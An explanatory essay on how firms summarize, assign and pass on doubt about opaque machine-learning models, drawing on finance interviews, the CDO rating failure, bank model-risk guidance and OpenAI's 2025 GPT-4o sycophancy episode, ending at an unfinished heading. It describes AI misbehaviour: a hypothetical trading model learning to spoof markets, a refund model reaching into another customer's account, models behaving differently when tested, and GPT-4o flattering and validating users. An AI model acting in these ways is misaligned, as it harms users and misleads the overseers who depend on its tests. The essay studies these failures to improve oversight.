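# How organizations handle and share out uncertainty about opaque AI models

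## Opaque models and the doubt they leave in a firm

Banks, trading firms and software companies do a growing share of their work with machine-learning models, programs that get their behavior from data instead of from rules a programmer wrote. Many of these models are opaque, meaning that nobody, including their makers, can fully explain how a given input leads to a given output. A firm can test an opaque model and find that it works, but still not know why it works or when it will stop working. Someone has to bear the remaining uncertainty, whether a developer, an internal checker, a risk committee, a user, a customer or an insurer.

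A firm can also refuse to use the model. Hansen and Borch (2021), in *The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine‐learning‐driven finance*, report such a case at a large UK-based hedge fund. A quant (a specialist in mathematical trading models) worked on a model with ten years of good backtests, which are trial runs on past market data that show what a model would have earned. Senior management would not trade it because, they said, "You cannot explain where the predictions are coming from," and the developers could not. The quant thought this was something of a shame, since the model was "the best we had ever done", but accepted that the fund could not trade on a model it could not explain.

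By turning the model down, the fund gave up whatever it would have earned, and nobody will ever know how much that was. But the managers had a decent reason, which was that the model might be overfitted. A model overfits when it treats accidental noise in its training data as a pattern. The usual check is to run it on data that played no part in its training. If it does very well on the old data and badly on the new, it has overfitted. Even ten years of backtests can mislead, because a team that tries many models on the same ten years and keeps the best one will sometimes keep one that was only lucky. A reason why the pattern ought to exist (say, that pension funds all rebalance at the end of the quarter) would be separate evidence. An opaque model gives the managers no such reason to examine, so the backtest is their only evidence.

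Hansen and Borch interviewed 45 people who worked with machine learning, and 12 of them discussed overfitting as a current problem. Others worried about what a model they did not understand would do in a market crash. Like the hedge fund, the asset managers Man Group and BlackRock have shelved models they found too opaque to explain. A smaller number of firms have instead committed entirely to complex models.

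### Where the opacity comes from

A linear regression can predict a share's return by multiplying a few known quantities, such as the company's price-to-earnings ratio and its recent price movement, by fixed numbers and adding up the results. Anyone can read those numbers and work out how the prediction changes if earnings fall. A neural network making the same prediction also multiplies and adds, but in many small units arranged in layers, each feeding the next. Its multipliers are called weights, and large language models have billions of them. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the network's errors on the data. Programmers don't choose the weights, and a single weight usually doesn't represent anything a person could name. A quant at a US hedge fund told Hansen and Borch that "you cannot keep track" with ten or more layers.

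This is only one way a model can be opaque. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine "thinks"* (2016) separates three sources of opacity: a firm may keep the model secret, the people looking at it may lack the technical skill to read it, or its scale and workings may make it unintelligible even to a skilled reader with full access. Disclosure removes secrecy and training supplies the missing skill, but neither would have helped the hedge fund, which owned its model and employed the people who had built it. Hansen and Borch call the remaining problem, the inability to explain how or why a model reaches its predictions, *critical model uncertainty*.

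In a working firm the three sources overlap. Trading firms guard their source code closely, and one former portfolio manager told Hansen and Borch that a model should be complex enough that rivals cannot easily copy it, so some of the complexity is there for secrecy. Skills are uneven too. Traders with degrees in mathematics or physics forget the mathematics after a couple of years without practice. *The end of theory?* (Svetlova and Arnoldi 2026), an essay based on 22 interviews in the finance industry, describes an AI developer at a large investment bank who had never studied finance and knew none of its standard models. At one investment bank the AI developers worked in a separate unit from the traditional quants, and neither group knew much about the other's work.

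Software for explaining models has helped less than one might hope. Tools such as SHAP and LIME estimate which inputs counted most toward a particular output. Svetlova and Arnoldi disagree with several of their interviewees, who said that such methods had dealt with the problem. An example from one of the interviews seems to me decisive in Svetlova and Arnoldi's favor, at least for these tools. A bank's model rejects a loan application, and the explanation given is "length of employment". This doesn't show whether the applicant has been in the job too short a time, and so might get fired, or too long, with no raise in prospect.

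Svetlova and Arnoldi also cite a 2024 Bank of England survey in which 34 percent of financial firms claimed a "complete understanding" of the AI they used and 46 percent a partial one. Some of that 34 percent may well use simple models, but even the makers of a large neural network don't completely understand it.

### Can a firm calculate its way out?

Most writing on this question starts from a distinction drawn by the economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) uses *risk* for doubt that can be measured and *uncertainty* for doubt that cannot. An insurer covering ten thousand similar houses faces risk, because it knows roughly how many will burn, though not which ones. Uncertainty arises when there is no such group of similar cases, generally because the situation is nearly unique. Knight's best example is a person's judgment about the future course of events.

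An opaque model mixes measured odds with guessed ones. Knight observed that a person may estimate a probability and also doubt the estimate, so that the confidence they feel is the product of two fractions. Suppose that a model puts the chance of a share rising at 90 percent, and that a manager sees a 70 percent chance that the model still works as it did in its backtests. The product is 63 percent, which is a lower bound because the share might rise even if the model has broken. The 90 percent is based on a long run of past predictions that anyone can count, but the 70 percent has very little evidence behind it, because nobody has a large set of similar models in similar markets whose failures they could count. The manager can still act on the 70 percent, and Knight thought that for someone facing a single decision it makes no practical difference whether the odds are measured or guessed.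 But nobody can check the guess, and there may not be enough similar cases for its errors to cancel out.

In passages that Hansen and Borch quote, Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, calls Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty "historical and changing rather than invariant" and holds that organizations can turn incalculable uncertainties into calculable risks. Credit ratings are an example. Lenders once had to judge a stranger's character. Rating agencies then collected records, sorted borrowers into classes and gave each a grade, which lenders came to treat as a measure of risk. The sociologist Bruce Carruthers, who studied that change, writes that it is "never entirely complete or successful".

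Others think Power's reply concedes too much to those who try to calculate uncertainty. Hansen and Borch quote Jocelyn Pixley, for whom the financial future is entirely unknowable and dividing it into parts with known probabilities is an illusion. Clarke (2021), in *The legacy of Frank H. Knight for the politics of financial governance*, argues that the crisis of 2007–2008 discredited the faith that well-designed institutions can turn financial uncertainty into risk. Clarke emphasizes Knight's paradox that a problem of knowledge exists only because the future differs from the past, yet can be solved only to the extent that the future resembles the past. This paradox applies to every backtest. Clarke concludes that regulators should still govern, but by experiment and deliberation, and should expect surprises.

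I think the two sides are partly answering different questions. Power is right about what organizations do, and Knight allowed that even true uncertainties show some regularity when grouped, so a bank with several hundred models could learn something from how often they fail. But an organization can produce a probability without having learned anything. Power grants this elsewhere. In *Organizational encounters with risk*, he and Hutter suggest that talk of the high-impact, low-probability event may be "just a manner of framing ignorance" that people find acceptable. In a 2007 summary of his book *Organized Uncertainty* for *Risk & Regulation*, the magazine of CARR, a London research center on regulation, Power describes the spread of risk committees and risk officers as largely defensive, a way for organizations to show that they are well controlled. A developer of trading software made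 a similar point to Svetlova and Arnoldi, saying with some sarcasm that once an AI product complied with regulation, traders would have their excuse to rely on it heavily.

Firms sometimes base a numerical estimate of their uncertainty about a model on thousands of observations, and sometimes produce one with little data because a committee needs a number, so it is useful to ask what observations went into the estimate.

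### Misalignment and its early signs

A model that performs its task well can still do it in a way nobody wanted. For example, a firm might let a trading model keep learning from live trades and reward it only for profit. The model might then learn to place large orders and cancel them seconds later, because the appearance of demand moves the price in its favor. This is spoofing, a form of market manipulation. Because nobody at the firm intended it, it is also an example of *misalignment*, which means that a system pursues ends or uses means its makers did not intend. A model can be misaligned without having feelings or a plan.

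Misalignment of this kind is harder to catch than overfitting. An overfitted trading model loses money, and somebody eventually looks into the losses. The spoofing model makes money, and its misbehavior improves the profit figures that the firm watches most closely.

An *early sign* of misalignment is an observation that could reveal it before serious harm, but is ambiguous when someone makes it. Suppose a clerk notices that the model cancelled nearly all its orders in one stock, when it normally cancels many fewer. The clerk mentions this to three colleagues. An engineer suspects a bug, perhaps a timeout in the code that handles orders, and restarts the program. A security officer wonders whether an outsider has got into the account, changes the passwords, finds no intruder and closes the case. A trader dismisses the concern, saying that plenty of honest firms cancel most of their orders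 and that this model just has an aggressive style.

Their reactions are all reasonable. Bugs, stolen passwords and differences of taste are common in a trading firm, so the dull explanation is usually right. Each dull explanation also falls to a department that knows what to do about it, whereas no department may be responsible for a model that has learned to manipulate the market. The sign is also close to unique in Knight's terms, because the firm has no set of earlier cases for estimating how often a jump in cancellations means something worse.

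Opacity then removes the obvious way to settle the matter. If a programmer had written the trading rules, someone could find the line that cancels the orders and ask its author what it was for. A clearing bank in Hansen and Borch's study does something similar with its clients' trading programs: when the pattern of trades looks odd, the bank phones the client and asks whether something has broken or the strategy has changed. With an opaque model there is nobody to phone. (One can put the question to a language model, but the answer is one more output that nobody can fully explain.)

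One of Svetlova and Arnoldi's interviewees observed that when finance professionals can't explain a correlation, they make up a reason afterwards so that it feels intuitive. Another said, apparently without alarm, that people could take "whatever economic intuition story they want" from the results. This is mostly harmless when the correlation is harmless, but when it is an early sign of a problem, a plausible story stops people from looking further.

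### Four things to do with the doubt

Knight listed six ways of dealing with uncertainty. People can group many cases together, hand the uncertainty to specialists who are willing to bear it, gain more control over events, predict them better, spread the losses over more people, or avoid uncertain activities altogether. The hedge fund chose avoidance, as did a bank in Svetlova and Arnoldi's interviews, which gave up on AI models for credit decisions, went back to rules and aimed to keep AI for the simplest cases.

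A firm that wants to use an opaque model will test it and try to understand it better, which is Knight's prediction and control, but some doubt will remain. The firm can handle that doubt in four ways, and most large firms use several at once. It can summarize the doubt by reducing test results to a score or a verdict. It can assign the doubt to someone, such as a checking team or a committee. It can price the doubt by setting aside money for losses or paying an insurer. Or it can pass the doubt on to users and customers through warnings and contracts; Hutter and Power describe organizations as "producers and exporters of risk" as well as handlers of it.

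All four have legitimate uses. A board cannot read every test log, and a firm that has set money aside for a model's errors can survive them. For misalignment, however, the narrower test of each is whether an early sign still reaches someone who can act on it.

In the example of the clerk and the cancelled orders, a firm that summarizes its uncertainty may lose the jump in cancellations in an average and report that the model passed. If the summary lists odd cases separately, the jump could reach the one manager able to switch the model off. If the firm assigns the uncertainty, the clerk's note may go to a checking team that understands it, or to a team that has no say over the model. If the uncertainty is priced, higher insurance premiums for unexplained trading give the firm a reason to investigate, while a reserve that comfortably covers the expected fine gives it a reason not to. And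 if the firm has sold the model, the person who notices the cancellations may work for the customer, under a contract that makes the customer responsible for the model's behavior, and have no way to reach the people who trained it.

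## How test results are reduced to a verdict

A manager who could switch off a misbehaving model rarely sees the raw observations about it, because someone summarizes them first. In *Organizations* (1958), the organization theorists James March and Herbert Simon called this *uncertainty absorption*, meaning that a person draws an inference from a body of evidence and passes on the inference instead of the evidence. Hansen and Borch retell March and Simon's harmless example, in which someone turns questionnaire data into statistical tables and the rest of the organization works from the tables.

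Suppose a firm wants a language model to answer customers' refund requests. A tester runs it on a few hundred made-up requests, reads the transcripts and concludes that it handles refunds correctly. The tester sends the head of product this conclusion and a score, but not the transcripts. The tester also leaves out reasons for doubt, such as the four answers that nearly counted as failures and the kinds of request that there was no time to write.

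The head of product can still check whether the score is impossible or contradicts last month's report. But checking whether the conclusion follows from the transcripts requires the transcripts themselves, so the head of product ends up judging the tester instead. March and Simon wrote that such a recipient has to rely on confidence in the source and knowledge of the source's biases. That works tolerably well between two people who share an office and know each other's habits, but by the time the conclusion has gone through four departments, nobody knows whose biases to allow for.

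Hansen and Borch point out that the evidence is knowable and that people pass on a condensed version because it is more practical, so this isn't uncertainty in Knight's sense. A firm can therefore undo uncertainty absorption for as long as it keeps the full evidence, though someone has to spend time going through it.

March and Simon also thought that people use uncertainty absorption, "consciously or unconsciously, as a technique for acquiring and exercising power". Whoever draws the inference decides what everyone afterwards takes as given. If the tester writes "handles refunds correctly", the next meeting will be about the launch date, because the tester has more or less settled whether to launch. The head of product has some of this power too, and can demand a yes or a no, which prevents the tester from answering "probably". Scholars have cited *Organizations* for decades but seldom tested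 its claims, so this account is plausible but not well established.

### A clearing bank's anomaly detector

A machine learning model can draw the inference. Hansen and Borch's evidence comes from 182 interviews, 45 of them with people who used machine learning. Their research team held the interviews between late 2017 and late 2020 at hedge funds, trading firms, banks, exchanges and regulators. Their most detailed case is the clearing division of a large European bank, which phones clients whose trades look odd.

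The division settles derivatives trades and lends clients money to make them, so it needs to know how much a client might lose. Every day a small risk team estimates each portfolio's worst likely loss over the next day and asks for collateral to match. It uses a variant of value-at-risk, a standard statistic for how much a portfolio could lose over a set period, with a set probability, in normal markets. Many clients trade through computer programs that can send a few hundred orders a second. The head of the team was worried that one of these programs might break, which the statistical models would not catch.

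Since about 2014 the division had been storing its transaction data, eight to ten million trades a day worldwide. The head guessed that the data might reveal a broken program but knew little about how to look, so he or she hired a machine-learning specialist. The team then built a neural network that learns the usual patterns in the data without labeled examples and flags anything very different from the rest. The head gave the example of a client who normally trades once a second, or once every fifteen minutes, and suddenly makes ten thousand trades in one second.

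Here the network absorbs the uncertainty. It reduces millions of trades to some flags, and the risk managers work from the flags. Hansen and Borch describe the benefit and the drawback using terms from the French sociologist Laurent Thévenot. *Natural uncertainty* is doubt about events and other people's actions that common standards can reduce, as a common price helps strangers to trade. *Critical uncertainty* arises when people have no agreed way to interpret an action. Thévenot's example is donating blood, which is neither quite a sale nor simply an act of sympathy. Hansen and Borch's critical model uncertainty goes further, because people may have no workable interpretation of some neural networks at all. They argue that the detector reduces the bank's natural uncertainty about its clients and, in doing so, creates critical uncertainty about the detector.

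The argument is stronger for the trades the network ignores than for the ones it flags. When it flags a client by mistake, the bank phones and the client explains. Nobody phones about unflagged trades, so a miss can go unnoticed until a client defaults. The head's own example hardly needs a neural network, because a rule that counts trades per second would catch it, and anyone could read the rule. The network is worth having for subtler patterns, where nobody can say in advance what it will overlook.

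When Hansen and Borch call the new uncertainty "more profound", they are describing its kind. Their interviews don't measure its amount, and the bank may well have had less doubt overall with the detector than without it. They also suggest that the power March and Simon described increasingly lies with machines. In this bank, at least, it seems to lie with the team's only machine-learning specialist, whose boss initially knew little about such algorithms.

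Explanation software doesn't remove this doubt, as the rejected loan application showed. It doesn't make clear how a factor causes the outcome, so a person can't judge the explanation or act on it. Svetlova and Arnoldi call this missing quality *causability*, and they found no convincing sign that finance has achieved it. Academic methods for working out causes are improving, but few financial firms use them.

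Judging a model depends partly on knowing what caused the patterns it learned. Suppose a credit model marks down people who have been in the same job for a long time, because a big local employer was laying off older staff during the years its training data cover. Someone who knew about the layoffs would expect the model to go wrong once they ended. If they knew only that "length of employment" mattered, they wouldn't know when to stop trusting the model and would have to rely on test scores. One of Svetlova and Arnoldi's interviewees said that the relevant data in finance often come to only a few hundred observations, and that this makes it easy to misjudge how much a statistical test of an AI model can show.

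### From no failures to "safe"

A few hundred tests can put an upper bound on a model's failure rate. Suppose the tester ran the refund model on 300 requests and found no failures. If the model fails on a fraction *p* of requests, and the tests are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. At a failure rate of 1 percent, that chance is about 4.9 percent. So if the true rate were 1 percent or higher, a clean run would happen less than one time in twenty, and statisticians would call 1 percent the 95 percent upper bound.

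The *rule of three* is a shortcut for estimating the 95% upper bound on the failure rate *p*, which is about 3/*n* after *n* tests with no failures. The exact bound is the value of *p* at which (1 − *p*)ⁿ equals 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so taking logarithms of both sides shows that *np* is about 3.

A failure rate of up to one percent means up to 10,000 failures over a million refund requests. The model might also never fail, and a tester can't distinguish the two cases with 300 tests. A model that fails once in every thousand requests will pass all 300 about 74 percent of the time. To lower the bound to one in a million, the tester would need three million tests without a failure.

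The bound also assumes that the firm tested one model once. If it tests twenty versions that each fail 1 percent of the time, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one passes every test, and the firm will want to launch that version.

The tester's spreadsheet shows no failures in 300 requests, all in English and for orders under $200. In the report, the tester shortens this to "refund test: passed", which omits both limits and the fact that 300 requests without a failure can't confidently rule out a failure rate of about 1 percent. The launch memo lists that result with eleven other passes and states that the model is safe to release, and a salesperson then tells a client that it is safe. Nobody has lied, and each person has shortened the previous statement only a little. Together, though, they have turned a record of 300 requests into a prediction about a million that nobody has sent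 yet.

The prediction assumes that the tests resemble real use. The rule of three treats the 300 requests as random draws from the requests the model will receive, but the tester made them up, knowing how refunds work. Real customers are angrier and vaguer, and a few are trying to cheat. If the 300 requests were ten rewordings each of thirty basic ones, the effective number of tests might be closer to thirty, which would put the upper bound on the failure rate at 3/30, or 10 percent. Some models can also recognize a test and behave differently in it, which more tests of the same kind would not reveal.

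Even when tests closely match how a model is used, that match can weaken over time. Svetlova and Arnoldi's interviewees keep checking their models for *drift*, a gradual loss of accuracy as new data come in. One warned that drift can happen so fast that it is hard to intervene in time.

The verdict also depends on what counts as a failure. Suppose that in run 212 the model tried to open a different customer's account before issuing the correct refund. The tester's script checks only the refund amount, so it records a pass. A pass-or-fail count doesn't record early warning signs like this one separately, and runs that contain them usually count as passes because the model completed the task.

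### When one team's verdict is another team's evidence

The word "passed" often reaches more people than the launch memo does, because other teams build on it. The most expensive example on record is the grading of mortgage debt by credit rating agencies before the crisis of 2007–2008. *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (MacKenzie, 2011) reconstructs how the agencies did this, using 87 interviews and documents from the time.

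A mortgage-backed security is a claim on the payments from a pool of home loans. Banks divide the claims into layers called tranches. The bottom tranche takes the first losses, the next one loses money only when the bottom one has nothing left, and the top one gets the best grade, AAA. A collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, can repeat the process. Its makers pool tranches from many mortgage securities, often middling ones graded BBB, and divide the pool into tranches again. Most of the resulting product got a grade of AAA.

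One group at each rating agency rated mortgage securities and another rated CDOs. When CDOs made of mortgage securities appeared, the CDO group used the first group's ratings as inputs and did not look at the mortgages again. This saved a lot of work, and the agencies already did the same with CDOs made of corporate debt.

The CDO group had to add one number of its own, the correlation, which describes how strongly the securities tend to default together. The chance of heavy losses depends greatly on it. With 100 securities that each have a 5 percent chance of defaulting, the chance that 20 or more default is about one in ten million if they default independently, but one in twenty if they all default together or not at all.

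Mortgage securities had defaulted too rarely to give a reliable estimate of the correlation between their defaults. Standard & Poor's used 0.3, the figure it already used for companies in the same industry, and Moody's used something close to it. One analysis had found a correlation of only 0.06 between losses on pairs of mortgage pools from 1995 to 2002, which made 0.3 look cautious. But house prices did not fall nationwide in those years, so the data could not show what would happen if they did.

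MacKenzie's main point is that the agencies counted the benefit of diversification twice. The first group's grades already included credit for spreading the loans around the country. Most of the remaining risk was of the kind that hits every region at once, which spreading does little to reduce. The CDO group worked from those grades and gave credit for spreading again.

Around 2006 some CDO specialists at one agency tried modeling the mortgages and the securities together, out of what one of them called "intellectual curiosity". The correlation was about 0.8. Another of MacKenzie's interviewees said that even 0.5 would have made CDOs built from middling tranches unprofitable. But dealing with these CDOs was not then part of the specialists' job. They also considered their own modeling crude, and they "never wrote it up".

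The grades they left alone turned out badly wrong. MacKenzie sets the default rates that Standard & Poor's assumed for mortgage securities in its CDO model against what happened to subprime securities issued from 2005 to 2007:

| Grade | Three-year default rate assumed in June 2006 | Share in default by July 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.008% | 0.10% |
| A | 0.088% | 29.21% |
| BBB | 0.488% | 56.10% |
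| BBB− | 0.881% | 66.67% |

In October 2008 the International Monetary Fund put the losses on CDOs made of such securities at $290 billion.

MacKenzie's comparison of two kinds of CDO suggests that the division of labor at the rating agencies mattered, as well as their financial incentives. He accepts that the agencies felt pressure over market share. Some CDOs contained tranches of other, corporate CDOs. A single group rated both layers of these, and it went back to the underlying corporate debts, which people in the trade call a drilldown. These products never grew to nearly the scale of the mortgage-based ones. The comparison isn't clean, since a drilldown through several pools of mortgages was much harder to compute. Still, issuers paid the agencies for both kinds of rating, and the agencies did the drilldown only where one group rated both layers.

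Even people who had studied the mortgages closely could trust a verdict that rested on them. A group of traders at Morgan Stanley expected many borrowers to default and bet $2 billion against BBB mortgage tranches. To cover the cost of maintaining the bet, they sold insurance on roughly $16 billion of AAA tranches of CDOs, which consisted largely of the same kind of BBB tranches they were betting against. They lost $9 billion. MacKenzie's best guess is that they simply assumed anything rated AAA was much safer than anything rated BBB.

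The traditional buyers of BBB tranches, who used to check deals for themselves, had left the market. They had been given about a week to analyze a deal. By 2005–6, CDOs were buying about 90 percent of new subprime BBB tranches, and there was often less than a day for analysis.

A company that builds a product on another firm's AI model is in much the same position as the CDO group. It receives a verdict on the model and tests only the layer it has added. If it uses a second copy of the model to check the first copy's work, it may assume that the two will rarely make the same mistake. That assumption needs evidence, just as the 0.3 did.

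### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The specialists who found the correlation of 0.8 told nobody who could use it. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, the people deciding on a release did receive a warning, but they went ahead anyway. The main source is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on May 2, 2025, a week after the release.

The release was an update to GPT-4o, a language model in ChatGPT. OpenAI trains such models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting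 *sycophancy*.

Sycophancy is a model's habit of pleasing users instead of helping them honestly. In this case the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This was clearly misalignment, because OpenAI had not intended the behavior and its published rules for model behavior, the Model Spec, explicitly discourage sycophancy.

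Before the launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of questions. The results generally looked good, including those on behavior. In an A/B test, the small number of users who got the new version seemed to like it. Experienced model designers also talked to the model, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", and some reported that its behavior "felt" slightly off. Their worries were more about a change in tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

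People at OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and researchers there were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But none of the tests before launch measured sycophancy. The safety evaluations that could stop a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users.

OpenAI therefore had to decide whether good metrics outweighed a few experts' unease. It launched because of the positive signals from users, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call".

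The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects users' reports from the episode. One user told ChatGPT they had stopped their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

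The testers' remark was an early and correct sign of misalignment. It was not lost when the results were summarized, since the people who decided on the launch knew about it. But they weighed it against scores that could not have shown it was wrong. With no tests for sycophancy, the rule of three gives no upper bound on its rate. The A/B test was arguably worse than no evidence. People tend to like flattery, so a more sycophantic model could be expected to do well in it, much as the spoofing model does well on profit.

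Hindsight makes the choice look easier than it was. OpenAI does not report how often its testers had found a model slightly off before an update that turned out fine. If they said so every time, it was reasonable to discount them. "Slightly off" also doesn't give anyone much to investigate. But OpenAI expected the update to be "fairly subtle", so delaying it a few weeks to find out what the testers had noticed would probably have done little harm.

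OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even on qualitative evidence and even when the A/B tests looked good. It would announce small updates as well as large ones and explain their known limitations.

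At the end of July 2025, the Georgetown Law technologists noted that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not separately arranged to have them independently verified. Outsiders could read a fair amount about the evidence, but the technologists still listed as an open question who had been accountable for authorizing the release.

### What a summary could carry

Executives still have good reason to rely on summaries rather than read the evidence themselves. Reading 300 transcripts from one test of one model takes 25 hours at five minutes each. The volume in financial markets is far larger. Hansen and Borch cite a figure of about 50 billion quotes, cancellations and trades a day for the US brokerage regulator FINRA to monitor. A good summary can also show changes that a person reading transcripts one after another would probably miss. For example, a table will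 show that a model's failure rate rose from 1 to 2 percent between versions.

A summary can be short and still contain more than a verdict. The refund model's tester could have written this:

> The model had no failures in 300 test requests, but it could still fail as many as 1 in 100. We made up the requests ourselves, all in English and for orders under $200. We did not test customers who lie. In run 212, the model tried to open another customer's account before giving the right refund, and we don't know why. One of our three testers would delay the launch until we find out. The transcripts are in the refunds folder.

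An executive can read that summary in half a minute. It gives the size of the remaining doubt and the conditions under which the number applies. A team that wants to build on the result can see that it doesn't cover large orders, and can go back to the transcripts, as the CDO group could have gone back to the mortgages. The summary also includes the odd run, even though it counted as a pass, and the testers' disagreement, which would otherwise be lost once they agreed on a one-word verdict.

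The most useful sentence in a summary of test results may be the one that states what nobody tested. If a summary at OpenAI had stated, next to the testers' unease, that no evaluation covered sycophancy, it would have been harder to treat the good scores as an answer to that unease. It is unclear from OpenAI's account whether the decision-makers saw such a statement.

People stop reading the caveats in longer summaries if every report ends with the same six. The tester also still chooses which odd runs to mention, and so keeps some of the power that March and Simon described. The head of product could also ask for five transcripts picked at random. These are enough to show how the tester grades and whether this tester's "passed" means much. They are a poor way to look for rare events, because they would have less than a 2 percent chance of including run 212.

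## Who checks the model in a bank

A tester who finds something like run 212 has to report it to someone, and large banks have unusually detailed rules about who that is. Many use an arrangement called the *three lines*. The first line is the business units that take a risk, the second is a risk department that oversees them, and the third is internal audit, which checks both.

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, set out these duties for models in detail in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known to bankers as SR 11-7. It doesn't use the phrase "three lines", but it divides the work in much the same way, into ownership, controls and compliance. US regulators replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter and looser text in April 2026, but banks had fifteen years to organize themselves around the old one, and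 it is still the better guide to who does what.

### Five signatures on a loan model

Suppose a bank's head of personal lending wants a model to help decide who gets a loan. A developer receives a statement of the model's purpose and the records of 200,000 past loans, and trains a neural network to predict which applicants will repay. The developer counts a loan as repaid if the customer has cleared it or is up to date on payments after two years. Some customers cleared their loans by taking out a bigger one from the same bank. The network therefore learns to favor applicants who will keep refinancing and get deeper into debt, which nobody at the bank intended.

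The developer signs the documentation. The Federal Reserve and OCC wanted it to be detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how the model operates, which is hard to do for a neural network. The developer can refuse to use data that look unsuitable, but has no formal say in whether the model is launched.

Next, the head of lending receives the model and signs for it as its owner. Under SR 11-7, the owner has "ultimate accountability" for the model's use and performance, and must make sure it is validated. The head of lending can decline to use the model but has little reason to, because lending is up and few loans go bad. The regulators noted in 2011 that users seldom challenge a result that favors them, and may think a model is low-risk simply because its results look good.

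*Validation* means checking whether a model performs as expected and where its limits lie. The validator, who had no part in building the model, receives the documentation, data and code, repeats some of the developer's tests, adds others and signs a report on the model's weaknesses. Under SR 11-7, a bank was supposed to keep a model with significant deficiencies out of use, or run it under very tight constraints, until someone fixed them, and to reject a model that nobody could fix. A validator can refuse to endorse a model, but often only someone more senior can block it.

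In this bank, a risk committee decides whether to approve the model. Its members receive the validator's report, or more likely the executive summary, and the chair signs the approval. They can turn the model down, limit it to loans under $10,000, or let the bank use it temporarily while the validator finishes. They also tell the board about serious model risks.

Months later, internal audit receives the list of models, the validation reports, the dates and the limits on use. The auditor signs a report to the board on whether the whole process works. Auditors don't repeat the validation and can't refuse a model, but they can report that the validators lacked the skill or standing to do their job.

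All five people can do their jobs carefully and still miss the refinancing. The committee reads the validator's report and the auditor checks that the validator wrote one, so if the validator doesn't ask what counts as "repaid", probably nobody will.

### What makes a challenge effective

SR 11-7's guiding principle was *effective challenge*, which means critical review by people who can find a model's limitations and get the model changed. The Federal Reserve and OCC thought this required incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus depends on loan volume will tend to find few faults. One who has never worked on lending may not know that customers refinance. One who reports to the head of lending may find and document a problem but be unable to stop the launch.

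Influence is the hardest of these to judge from outside, since every bank will claim that its validators have it. The regulators suggested looking for a pattern of cases in which validation changed a model or its use. An auditor could ask for the ten most recent cases. If there are none, either the bank's developers are unusually good or its validators have little influence.

### The American guidance of 2026

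The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) jointly issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) on April 17, 2026. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It keeps effective challenge, which it now describes in terms of expertise, independence and standing, but loosens much of the rest of the earlier guidance.

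A bank is now supposed to match its checks to each model's *materiality*, which depends on the model's purpose and its exposure. Exposure is how much the model's output affects business decisions, and might be measured by the size of a loan portfolio. A model whose purpose is to help the bank meet regulatory requirements is generally more material. SR 11-7 also told banks to consider materiality, but it recommended reviewing every model at least once a year. SR 26-2 sets no such minimum, and a bank may only need to list a model it deems immaterial, monitor it and notice if it becomes important.

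This gives validators more time for the models that could bankrupt the bank. But banks often try a new kind of model on a small portfolio first, when finding a fault costs them the least. If the loan network starts with $5 million of loans, validators may check it least thoroughly then.

The agencies also changed their guidance on using a model before validation is complete. In 2011 the accepted reason was a lack of data or a similar limitation, but SR 26-2 gives "an urgent business need" as its example. Under both texts, the bank should tell people about the model's limits and add controls, such as a cap on its use. A validator can check whether data are missing, but will find it harder to dispute a claim of urgency, which the head of lending can nearly always make. (JPMorgan hurried a new risk model through review shortly before its "London Whale" trading losses of 2012.) SR 26-2 also lacks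 two sentences that would help a validator dispute such a claim, one giving control staff the authority to restrict models and one calling for the rejection of models with severe flaws.

The Federal Reserve and the other agencies also now hold that good validation depends on "the rigor and effectiveness of the review rather than on organizational structure". This is a smaller change than it appears, because in 2011 the regulators had already called independence a means and not an end, and had let developers do some of the validation themselves if an independent party reviewed it.

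The sentence on enforcement probably weakened validators' standing the most: "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Under a footnote, regulators may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) words this slightly differently: non-compliance "alone" brings no criticism. Under either wording, a validator can no longer win an argument by pointing out that an examiner will object to the bank's departure from the guidance. The validator has to show that the model is unsafe or unlawful, or persuade the head of lending that it is a bad model.

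One argument for the looser approach is that not using a model can also be risky. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion piece in American Banker, describes SR 26-2 as recognizing this risk and SR 11-7 as a defense against bad models. The hedge fund that shelved its best model took the risk of not using one. But SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences, while SR 11-7 included "adverse consequences" of any kind. The narrower definition may not cover the harm from the refinancing model, which hurts customers first and may make the bank money for years.

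The validator has less information about a model bought from a vendor. In 2011 the regulators told banks to require evidence from the vendor about the model's development, test results and limitations, and to plan for losing the vendor. In SR 26-2 they acknowledge that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods, but they still want the bank to understand the product's design and track its results. If the vendor provides only a brochure and a score, the bank can track the results but can learn little about the design.

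### Which rules reach generative AI

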